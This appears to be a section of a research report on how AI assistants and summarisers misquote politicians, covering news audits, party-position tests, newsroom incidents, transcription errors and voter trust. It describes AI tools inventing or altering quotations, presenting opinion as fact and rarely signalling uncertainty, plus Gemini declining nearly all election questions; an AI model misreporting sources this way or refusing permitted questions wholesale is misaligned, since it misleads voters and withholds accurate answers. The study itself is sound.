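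Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. Copilot quoted least and wrote the shortest answers, but 23% of its answers had significant problems with context, more than twice the rate of the others. An assistant can therefore reduce its misquotations by saying less, but doing so can leave out context that readers need.

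The 13% from the first audit and the 12% from the second can't show whether quotation became more accurate, because they measure different things. The BBC counted quotations, and the later audit counted answers. Counting answers can give a higher figure, since an answer with four quotations, one of them badly wrong, is one faulty quotation out of four and one faulty answer out of one. But the second figure covers only answers with problems that a journalist thought significant, while the first appears to include every altered quotation.

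One of the worst answers concerned a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Perplexity listed "Key Quotes" from the dispute, including a statement from a city council spokesperson that the BBC's journalist could not find anywhere. The journalist also could not trace a quotation from the Unite union elsewhere in the answer. Perplexity altered a third quotation, which was real. Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The two versions mean the same thing, so a checker that compares meanings would probably pass the altered one, even though it replaced her angry words with bureaucratic ones and presented them as a direct quotation.

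When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comic radio segment as if it were news. It changed the tense of the remark and added "non, non" at the end, but the more serious error was failing to tell the reader that the speaker was joking. Perplexity made a different mistake when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it the same question. It found nothing about the salute on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not made one. An assistant that finds no speech by a politician on school buses could likewise report that she opposes them.

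When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, although SVT had only reported what critics said. When asked what Marine Le Pen had done, ChatGPT said her situation was a turning point in French politics, which may be a reasonable opinion, without attributing it to anyone.

The assistants had more trouble with contested questions than with plain factual ones. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 40% of those on Orbán, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. BBC/EBU say this is partly because some subjects require an assistant to separate fact from opinion and attribute claims properly. Legislative debate consists mostly of claims that need this treatment, so the rates for contested questions are probably a better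 guide than the average rate to how well assistants handle it.

### How the audit's design affected its results

The audit's greatest strength is that it used real products and expert judges. A journalist who has covered a story can notice that ChatGPT wrote "experience" where the article had "preparation", an error an automatic checker might easily miss.

The wording of the questions was less realistic. Each one began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", naming the broadcaster that would grade the answer. Few people ask questions like that, and the instruction may have caused some of the errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, typically by writing "according to" the named broadcaster and then linking to another source or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. BBC/EBU suggest that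 Gemini was following the instruction only in how it worded its answers.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34% instead of 45%. The accuracy results depend much less on one product, since all four assistants had significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers.

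The judges also had an interest in the outcome. The broadcasters were assessing how AI companies treated their own journalism, and they used the results to call for regulation and more control over their content. Their examples can still be right, and anyone can check an altered quotation against the article. Their interest matters more for judgements such as "sufficient context", where a journalist may expect an answer to be as thorough as the outlet's article.

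Grades varied widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%. Among answers that quoted anything, the share with seriously faulty quotations ranged from 2% to 25%. Language and the supply of online sources may explain some of this, but BBC/EBU acknowledge that differences in how journalists applied the grades probably contributed. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the common questions, too few to rank languages reliably.

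The results could be better or worse than they would be for parliamentary debates, because they are based on news articles rather than transcripts. Articles are short and explain who people are, which makes them easier to report faithfully than a long debate. But several articles may word the same remark slightly differently, and an assistant that combines them can produce a quotation that matches none of them. The Canadian journalist who checked the phrase "stupid trade war" suspected something like this. An official record gives one version of each speech and names the speaker.

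### Changes between the two BBC rounds

The BBC took part in both audits, so its own answers give a rough measure of progress. The comparison uses 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025, including some to questions that only the BBC asked. The last column gives the rates for all 22 broadcasters on the common questions.

| Significant issue | BBC, 2024 | BBC, 2025 | All broadcasters, 2025 |
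|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 6% |

With samples of this size, the fall from 51% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy errors from 31% to 25% could be. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot. Gemini's rate of significant errors dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The questions also changed between rounds, so some of the differences may be due to news topics that were easier or harder.

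The comparison may understate the progress, because the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free ones in 2025. Owen reports that the BBC also changed its website's settings for the first audit so that the assistants could read its articles. An assistant that obeys the BBC's usual restrictions would have to rely on other sources for a BBC interview with a politician.

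Companies have since replaced the models in these audits, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the second audit, the EBU (2025) and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The study of medical question answering showed that newer models usually copy accurately when given the source text and explicitly told to do so. But a public assistant has to find the right article first, and the Stanford audit suggests that finding it is now harder than copying from it accurately.

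### Tracing a quotation to its source

A reader who doubts a quotation may paste it into an assistant and ask where it came from. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on this task in February 2025, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. Researchers copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

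Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A reader who takes a broken link to mean that the publisher has withdrawn the article could mistake a genuine quotation for an invented one.

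Most of the tools rarely signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

The test was deliberately artificial. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so a correct answer was not always possible, though a tool could still have responded that it couldn't identify the source. The researchers also tested each excerpt only once per tool, and the same query might have produced a different answer on another day. Most importantly, the products have changed. A year later, Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, answered 95% of Stanford's multiple-choice questions correctly.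 Answering a question about a story is a different task from identifying where a passage came from, so that result doesn't prove that assistants can now trace quotations. Searching the official record for the exact words remains the safer way to trace a remark made in a legislature.

### Answers about party positions

Before elections, many voters care more about where a party stands than about what one member said. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs a website for these voters called Wahl-O-Mat. Parties receive a list of statements in advance, mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and may add an explanation. Because each party states its own position, researchers have an unusually clear standard for checking AI assistants' answers.

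Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* to test two AI voting-advice tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, shortly before the federal election of February 2025. Both tools used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from party programmes. The researchers asked each tool about five parties' positions on all 38 statements, wording every question in two ways. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%.

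Many of these differences are not errors of faithfulness, because the tools were reporting party programmes but were scored against a separate questionnaire. If a programme doesn't mention a subject, a faithful tool should say that it found no clear position. The researchers recorded such answers from WAHLWEISE as "neutral" and therefore marked them wrong whenever the party had chosen "agree" or "disagree" on the questionnaire.

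Answers that reversed a party's position are better evidence of a fault. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's stated position in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 of 380 answers. For example, the Free Democrats (FDP) agreed that new heating systems should be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat's answer cited the party's support for climate-friendly heating and openness to different technologies, and concluded that the party "could be opposed" to the proposal. One version began with "No". The retrieved material may have been accurate, but the party's opposition was the model's inference.

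Some of WAHLWEISE's errors contradicted the party programmes. It reported that the Social Democrats (SPD), the party of the chancellor at the time, had no clear position on military support for Ukraine, although their programme explicitly backed it. A voter could also get a different account of the same party by rephrasing the question. When the researchers dropped the word "neutral" and asked only whether a party agreed or not, the tool's answer changed from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement.

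Both tools were small projects that used older models, and by the last days before the election the researchers could no longer reproduce all of their results, especially those for Wahl.Chat. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, ran a more controlled test in May and June 2026. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash each party's own explanation from Wahl-O-Mat, or from its Dutch equivalent, and asked for the party's position. This is a fairer test of faithfulness because the researchers graded the models against the text they had given them. But it tested the models directly, without the search functions of a public assistant.

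The models scored 97% on a combined measure of faithfulness, impartiality and suitable confidence when they were given a clear passage. They did almost as well when the researchers placed the passage among irrelevant ones or secretly replaced it with the position of an ideologically distant party. The result with the replaced passage suggests that the models usually reported the text they were given, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

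The scores fell to 85% when the researchers made the passage vague, and to 80% when they added a passage that contradicted it. Models often attributed a definite position to the vague text. When German passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently reported the first and ignored the second. Politicians are often vague on purpose, and parties contradict themselves. If Hale had said only that the government would "look at support for rural operators", a summary in which she promised compensation would remove the ambiguity her opponents might want to question her about.

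All three models also tended to soften strong language, most of all for the right-wing AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. GPT-5.4 softened less when the researchers hid the parties' names, so the names seem to have influenced its wording. Perplexity similarly softened Sharon Graham's phrase "savage pay cuts". The size of the effect is uncertain, since three smaller language models graded the answers, nobody checked their grades, and they agreed less about softening than about other forms of bias. They failed between 9% and 17% of answers for softening, depending on the grader. The researchers had also rewritten the parties' explanations beforehand, which sometimes made the language stronger than the original.

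### When assistants decline to answer

An assistant can avoid misreporting a politician by refusing to answer, as Google's Gemini did for a time. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined questions about the 2024 British election, while ChatGPT generally answered them. In the tests described in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections. ChatGPT answered most of them, but its errors included the claim that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

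Refusals then became rare. In the broadcasters' 2025 audit, the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting both the common questions and those added by individual broadcasters. BBC/EBU cite NewsGuard research in which chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard links the change to live web search and believes that it led to more false answers. By the 2026 midterms, four of the five chatbots that NPR tested would produce lists of candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny.

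Refusing all political questions prevents errors but also withholds accurate answers, so it is more useful to decline only when the evidence is missing. Peters and colleagues tested whether models do this by removing the passage that contained the party's position. GPT-5.4 declined to state a position every time. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing, but often went on to answer from memory. When they did, Claude's answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen's 79%. The researchers think this was probably because the models' training data ran until close to the elections. The models would have no memory of a speech that Okoro gave last week, so an answer would be a guess based on what politicians like him usually say.

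## Documented cases in newsrooms, legislatures and government

Audits measure how often AI systems misreport what people said, but they usually stop at the system's answer. Case reports trace an error into a newspaper, a speech or a government office, and show which checks failed to stop it. They can't show how often this happens, because accurate summaries and unnoticed errors don't get reported.

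In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of failures for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Some were discovered by luck. An editor at the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only when an invoice arrived in a different name, and the columnist's article turned out to be AI-written. After critics found errors in an AI-assisted article on the technology site CNET, its editors reviewed all 77 articles made with the same tool and corrected 41 of them. Those were short explainers about money from the winter of 2022–23, so the correction rate is weak evidence about political reporting now. CNET could calculate the rate only because its editors also checked the articles that nobody had complained about.

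### When a summary turns into a quotation

On 14 April 2026, *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the paper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article, which credited the remark to a March speech. The remark appeared in print and stayed on the website until 1 May, when the *Times* replaced it with genuine quotations from an April speech.

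CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) quotes the editors' explanation that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation", which the reporter had not checked. The *Times* did not name the tool. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced more of the note, in which the editors add that Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" in the April speech. He may have used it on other occasions, but a summary of a politician's views is not evidence of the words he chose on a particular day. Searching a transcript of the speech would have exposed the problem in seconds.

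The newspaper group Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of its Irish arm, in March 2026 after he admitted publishing newsletters with false quotations. According to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*, he said he had relied on summaries from language models, "trusting they were accurate". OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google notebook tool. The broadcasters' 2025 audit implied a rate of roughly one faulty answer in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity. At that rate, a writer who took quotations from ten answers without checking would have about a 65% chance of using at least one faulty answer, if the errors were independent.

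The most fully documented case began in June 2024, when Aaron Pelczar started his first job in journalism at the Cody Enterprise, a small newspaper in Wyoming. CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival Powell Tribune, noticed that two officials quoted in one of Pelczar's stories sounded like a press release, although nobody had issued one. Baker found seven people who denied making statements that Pelczar had attributed to them, and reported this in *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns*. Pelczar told Baker that an AI tool might have made up the quotations, and he resigned.

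The state's governor, Mark Gordon, was one of the seven. In a story about proposed federal rules on heat at work, Pelczar quoted him as warning, as a private rancher, that the costs could be "crippling for small operations like ours". His spokesman said Gordon had made no public comment on the rule. A second story, about the new head of the state's wildlife agency, Angi Bruce, contained subtler errors. It quoted Gordon as calling her "incredibly talented", but Baker traced the remark to her predecessor, who seems to have made it in 2019. It also altered a genuine remark by Gordon about all the finalists for the job so that it referred only to Bruce's appointment.

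The invented remark about the heat rules did more harm because it attributed a position on a regulation to the governor. But it was easier to expose than the phrase "incredibly talented", since a search for the remark would find nothing.

Misquoted politicians may not complain, because they may not know they were misquoted. ABC News' *Wyoming reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake quotes and stories* reports that Gordon's staff learned of the false quotations only when Baker called them. The *Enterprise*'s editor, Chris Bacon, found that people thought the remarks invented for them sounded like something they would say. A shop owner told Baker that he "very well could have said" the words attributed to him. Legislators can read the official record and ask for corrections, but no such routine exists for everything a local paper prints.

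Baker caught Pelczar partly through the text around the quotations. For instance, an article about a parade ended with a sentence about how it was structured to put the most critical information first, which a chatbot had evidently written for its user. Newer models probably leave fewer such clues. The *Enterprise* removed most of the disputed quotations, added notes to the stories and printed a correction. It then began reviewing everything Pelczar had written, and by mid-August had found seven stories with AI-generated quotations attributed to six people. The paper had no policy on AI, and Pelczar said that his editors had been taking his work "at face value".

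Baker also interviewed Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, who suggested a safer approach. A reporter could give an AI tool the transcript of a school board meeting and ask it to point out potentially newsworthy items. The reporter could then follow up on those items. None of the tool's wording would reach the reader, but the reporter could still miss a story that the tool did not flag.

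### Summaries that newsrooms publish as products

During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, the American political news site Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" on its homepage without human editing. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*, the tool misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother at the convention. The A.V. Club's *Politico staff gear up for legal battle with management over AI* reports that staff also complained that a summary of the debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz credited Harris with things Joe Biden had done. A summariser could easily make such a mistake, since opponents often blame a vice-president for everything an administration does. The mistake matters because Harris was running for president, and her own record was one of the things voters had to judge.

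Techdirt adds that the tool copied Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", contrary to Politico's editorial guidelines. A neutral substitute would have softened what Vance said, but quoting the phrase and attributing it to him would have been faithful and followed the guidelines.

Politico's journalists took the company to arbitration through their union, the PEN Guild. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) alleged that the company had quietly removed errors without following its usual procedure for corrections. Roush's *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (2025) reported that management argued experimental tools were not subject to Politico's normal editorial standards.

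The arbitrator sided with the union in November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found factual errors and missing context in the summaries, and ruled that Politico had broken its contract by launching them without notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed and accuracy and accountability were sacrificed for it. The ruling also covered a tool that wrote policy reports for subscribers, one of which treated Roe v. Wade, the overturned abortion judgment, as current law. Politico has since agreed to shut that tool down and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

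The union had an interest in making the errors look bad, and most of the published detail comes from its side. The arbitrator's findings are stronger evidence because he heard from both sides. But he was deciding whether Politico had kept to a contract, and the union's account of his ruling doesn't include a count of the wrong summaries.

In December 2025 *The Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, in which AI hosts talk through the paper's articles, even though most scripts had failed its own tests. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reported that testers had rated between 68% and 84% of scripts unpublishable over three rounds. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended going ahead anyway, with a label warning that the podcasts could contain errors.

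*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff noticed misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. Some podcasts also presented a source's words as the newspaper's own position. This kind of error is more likely to mislead in audio, because listeners can't see quotation marks and rely on the host to signal where a quotation starts and ends.

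The failure rates cover more than misquotation, because testers could fail a script for other faults and had instructions to fail it if they were in doubt. The reports of false quotations come from unnamed staff, and Tani's articles don't show any of the quotations alongside the original. Still, the paper's head of standards acknowledged the errors and called them "frustrating for all of us". NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) mentions a note in the app that advises listeners to check the podcast against its source material, which would require them to read the articles the podcast was meant to save them from reading.

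An error at the *Sacramento Bee* in April 2026 got past human reviewers. The paper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites its journalists' articles for different audiences, and tells staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The *Bee* used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. According to CJR, one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers, and the reporters of the original story missed the error when they reviewed the new version. The *Bee* later removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

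In McClatchy's milder account, the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. In both accounts, the difficulty was attributing statements to witnesses who were not named. The original reporters may also have found the problem hard to spot because they already knew which woman had said what.

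### Errors that start in the transcript

A live summary of a debate has to start from the audio, because the official record isn't ready yet. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and any errors it makes are already in the text the summariser receives.

Many current transcription systems choose each word partly from the sound and partly from the words they have already written. This helps with mumbled speech, but the software can also fill a pause or a burst of noise with a fluent phrase that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper and found that about 1% of the transcribed segments contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Nearly 40% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common where the speaker paused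 for longer. The tests ran in 2023, so the rate is historical, but it gives an idea of scale. At 1%, the transcript of a debate split into 500 segments would contain about five passages that nobody had said.

A summariser given only the transcript can't distinguish these passages from real ones. Safeguards for exact quotation, such as ParliamentRAG's placeholders, can't either, so they would copy an invented phrase word for word.

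The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate counts every word equally. Okoro's sentence "It does not, and three of them in my district will close" has 12 words. If the software drops "not", the rate is 1/12, or about 8%, and the transcript wrongly has Okoro saying that the bill compensates rural operators. If it writes "shall" for "will", the rate is the same but the meaning hardly changes. Software with a low average error rate can therefore still reverse what a politician said.

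Software also has to work out who is speaking, a task known as diarisation. It divides the recording wherever the voice seems to change, and groups the stretches that sound like the same person. Another step then attaches a name to each group. Researchers score the division into speakers by time:

diarisation error rate = (speech missed + non-speech labelled as speech + speech given to the wrong person) ÷ total speech time

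Crediting ten seconds of a one-hour debate to the wrong person adds less than 0.3% to this rate. But Lindqvist's whole speech, in which she backs the cap and accuses Hale of guessing, would take less than ten seconds. If the software transcribed every word correctly but credited the speech to Okoro, the word error rate would be zero. Interruptions make such mistakes more likely, because two people talk at once and the second may say only a few words.

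A legislature can avoid many of these errors. Its staff may know which microphone was on and who had the floor. If it uses speech recognition to help produce the official record, as Hansard does, a reporter can still check the text against the recording. Outsiders who summarise a live stream often have neither advantage, but they could mark the summary as provisional and redo it from the official record once that appears.

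### Chatbots and speeches in legislatures

Euronews (2024) reported in October on the launch of the European Parliament's Ask the EP Archives, or Archibot, a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude. It draws on an archive of edited text containing more than two million documents dating back to 1952, including parliamentary proceedings. The archives were previously available only in French, and the chatbot makes them accessible in several European languages.

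Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises an 80% reduction in the time needed to search and analyse documents, but this is a vendor's figure and measures only speed. The evidence on accuracy is thin. *How not to deploy generative AI*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), draws on the Parliament's own documents, which show that it tested the system with 30 questions in French. One answer named a first president as "Robert Schuman 7", which ICCL suggests came from the address of a Brussels café that Claude had memorised.

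ICCL's account doesn't make clear which office the question concerned, because one sentence refers to the president of the European Commission and the next to the president of the Parliament. Schuman never led the Commission, but he became president of the Parliament's forerunner in 1958. The answer was therefore either plainly wrong or nearly right with a stray number attached. Thirty questions are also too few, because a system that answered all of them correctly could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 10%. A question about who held an office also doesn't test whether the chatbot can report a speech faithfully.

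Mistakes by a public chatbot have some chance of being noticed. But if Parlex, the British government's tool for searching and summarising parliamentary data, misreported an MP in a minister's briefing, the MP would probably never see the mistake. The minister might then answer an argument nobody had made, and Hansard would record the answer.

AI can also introduce false quotations into the speeches themselves. In a major speech in 2025, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, attributed a quotation to the journalist Elina Pahnke that ChatGPT had made up, according to OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). A faithful summary of the speech could still spread the false quotation, which only a check of Pahnke's own writing would expose.

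The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of such incidents, with summaries it labels as AI-generated. One of these, *AI-Generated Content Causes Misinformation and Media Scandal in Germany* (2026), groups politicians and media companies together without making clear who published what. The database is useful for finding cases, but the original reporting is a safer source for the details.

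More speeches are likely to contain AI-written passages. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that members and their staff already use AI to draft speeches, questions and amendments. The Parliament is building an internal platform, EPGenAI Hub, to stop them from pasting draft laws into public chatbots. This should help keep drafts confidential, but it won't by itself prevent false quotations, since the platform will offer models from some of the same companies that run the public chatbots.

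### The Australian trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran a test that, unlike the newsroom cases, included summaries of the same material written by people. According to RNZ (2024), ASIC had found reading all the submissions to parliamentary inquiries too onerous and considered them an "ideal and low risk" way to try out generative AI.

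Amazon Web Services carried out the trial for ASIC between 15 January and 16 February 2024, using submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. According to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the team tested several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B. They gave it five submissions and asked for summaries focused on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation. Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers scored the AI and human summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them.

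The human summaries scored 81% overall and the AI summaries 47%, according to Futurism. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives some of the separate scores, each out of 15. The AI scored 10 for coherence, against 12 for people, and 5 for its handling of recommendations, against 8. These gaps of 13 and 20 percentage points are smaller than the overall gap of 34, so the AI must have fallen further behind on at least one other criterion. People also earned only just over half the available points for recommendations.

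ASIC concluded that AI summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them and because the original documents sometimes presented the information better. The agency's chair was dissatisfied with the results, and ASIC shelved the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*.

Some of the coverage drew a much broader conclusion than the trial can support. interest.co.nz repeated the news site Crikey's verdict that AI was "worse than humans in every way" at summarising, but the trial tested one model for a few weeks on a handful of documents. Information Age (2024) noted that other models might produce different results. The number of documents is also uncertain. An ASIC official told a Senate committee that there were about 50. The team may have loaded 50 into the system and scored five, but the reports don't explain the difference.

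Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and stronger models were already available when the trial took place. By December 2026 it was several generations old, so its score doesn't indicate how a current model would perform on the same submissions. The trial's design is still useful, because blind scoring protected the AI summaries from prejudice, the criteria reflected what ASIC's staff needed, and the human scores showed how hard the task was. An agency could repeat the exercise cheaply with a current model and more submissions.

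The trial was public knowledge by March 2024, but ASIC disclosed the scores only later, when it answered written questions from the Senate's committee on artificial intelligence.

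## What the errors mean for democratic accountability

A Wyoming newspaper printed remarks that an AI tool had invented and attributed to the state's governor. Readers had little chance of spotting them, and some may have judged him by a position he never took. If this happened to many politicians and nobody corrected the errors, voters would be less able to judge representatives by what they had said and done.

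### The argument in steps

The argument that unfaithful summaries weaken accountability has six steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Voters judge representatives partly by what they say. Experiments on political scandals support this indirectly.
2. Few voters read the official record. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but the available surveys ask about news and not about Hansard.
3. Some voters learn what politicians said from AI systems. Surveys show that a minority use chatbots for news, but they don't measure how many ask about debates.
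4. These systems misreport some of what politicians say. Audits document this well.
5. Readers often fail to notice. A large experiment and a British survey point this way.
6. Voters therefore credit or blame politicians for the wrong things. This is plausible, but there is no direct test of it.

In the bus debate, a rural voter who reads only that Okoro "would vote for this bill tomorrow" might punish him for abandoning the operators he was defending. A voter who reads that Hale admitted the pilot had overspent might reward her for candour, though she made no such admission.

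An AI system can mislead voters who don't use one. The false Poilievre quotation reached readers through *The New York Times*, so surveys of chatbot use understate how many people such errors can reach.

### Use and trust

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across the countries it surveyed use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette notes that use is not rising in Britain or the United States. Chatbots are most popular with the young (17% of the youngest group, against 5% of the oldest) and with people who follow the news closely or hold strong political views. Most users therefore see other coverage too, which gives them some chance of spotting a mistake.

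Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but the share is 44% among those who use them. The BBC got a higher figure in Britain by asking about summaries in general. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), a BBC and Ipsos survey of 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 in May 2025, found that just over a third of adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did half of those under 35. In the foreword to their audit, the BBC and EBU write that the same third "completely trust" AI to do so, but the survey report uses only the word "trust".

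BBC/EBU add that 42% of adults would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Asked who was at fault, about 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% the company behind it and 13% the news provider. If people treat parliaments as they treat broadcasters, Hansard could lose some trust when a chatbot misquotes an MP and cites Hansard as the source, even though Hansard's text was correct. However, these answers are predictions about how people would react, and the BBC, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in showing that AI errors hurt publishers.

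A link to the source limits the damage only if readers follow it. Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. People may overstate such habits, and opening a news story takes less effort than finding one remark in a transcript.

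### Whether readers notice invented statements

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) tested how believable invented political answers are. The researchers took 520 real answers from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, but not the real answer, and asked for about 200 words in that person's manner.

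In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 Britons rated the answers on five-point scales for authenticity, relevance and coherence. They learned only at the end that AI had written some of the answers.

People who saw one answer at a time rated the invented answers as more authentic than the real ones. The effect size was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means neither version was rated higher overall and 1 means the invented answer was always rated higher. The effects for relevance (0.82) and coherence (0.84) were larger. The effect for authenticity fell to 0.28 when people saw both answers side by side, and to 0.25 in a separate group who also read a short biography of the speaker.

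When the researchers credited a real answer to a randomly chosen public figure, participants found it less authentic, so they were judging whether the words suited the speaker. A language model does well on that test because it produces what such a person would probably say.

An invented answer can suit a speaker and still misrepresent them. Participants judged 255 of the 520 invented answers to differ in content from the real ones. The researchers examined 50 of these pairs and found that the invented answer took a different stance in 13, so they estimate that about 13% of all the invented answers did. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 19%.

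In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the model answered a question that the real speaker had dodged, while the reverse happened only twice. Invented answers can hide evasions that voters may well want to hold against a politician. The invented answers also seldom included phrases such as "I think", which made the speakers seem more certain than they had been.

The experiment shows that invented answers are believable, but it is weaker evidence that readers can't detect them. Participants had no reason to suspect a fake, and the researchers asked them how authentic each answer seemed, not which were invented. Live speech can look clumsy in print, which may have counted against the real answers, although the researchers ruled out length and spelling mistakes as explanations. Agreement between raters was only modest. The task also differs from summarising, because the model had no source to follow.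 A summariser that turns "the average commuter" into "every commuter" makes a much smaller change, which is presumably harder to notice.

BBC and Ipsos showed half of their participants an AI news summary and the other half one with a note explaining that journalists had found errors in it. The share who disagreed that they trusted AI to summarise news for them was 11 percentage points higher in the group that saw the note. Every summary contained a real error, but the published findings don't show how many people spotted it without the note. The survey also recorded how quickly people agreed with a statement, to separate instinctive answers from considered ones. On that measure, 64% thought it important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% would question an AI summary.

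### When politicians disown their real words

If voters know that AI systems invent quotations, a minister who regrets a remark can claim that a chatbot made it up. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of this kind of lie the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had really said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a denial written by the researchers. One version emphasised how hard it has become to know what is true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. The rest saw no response.

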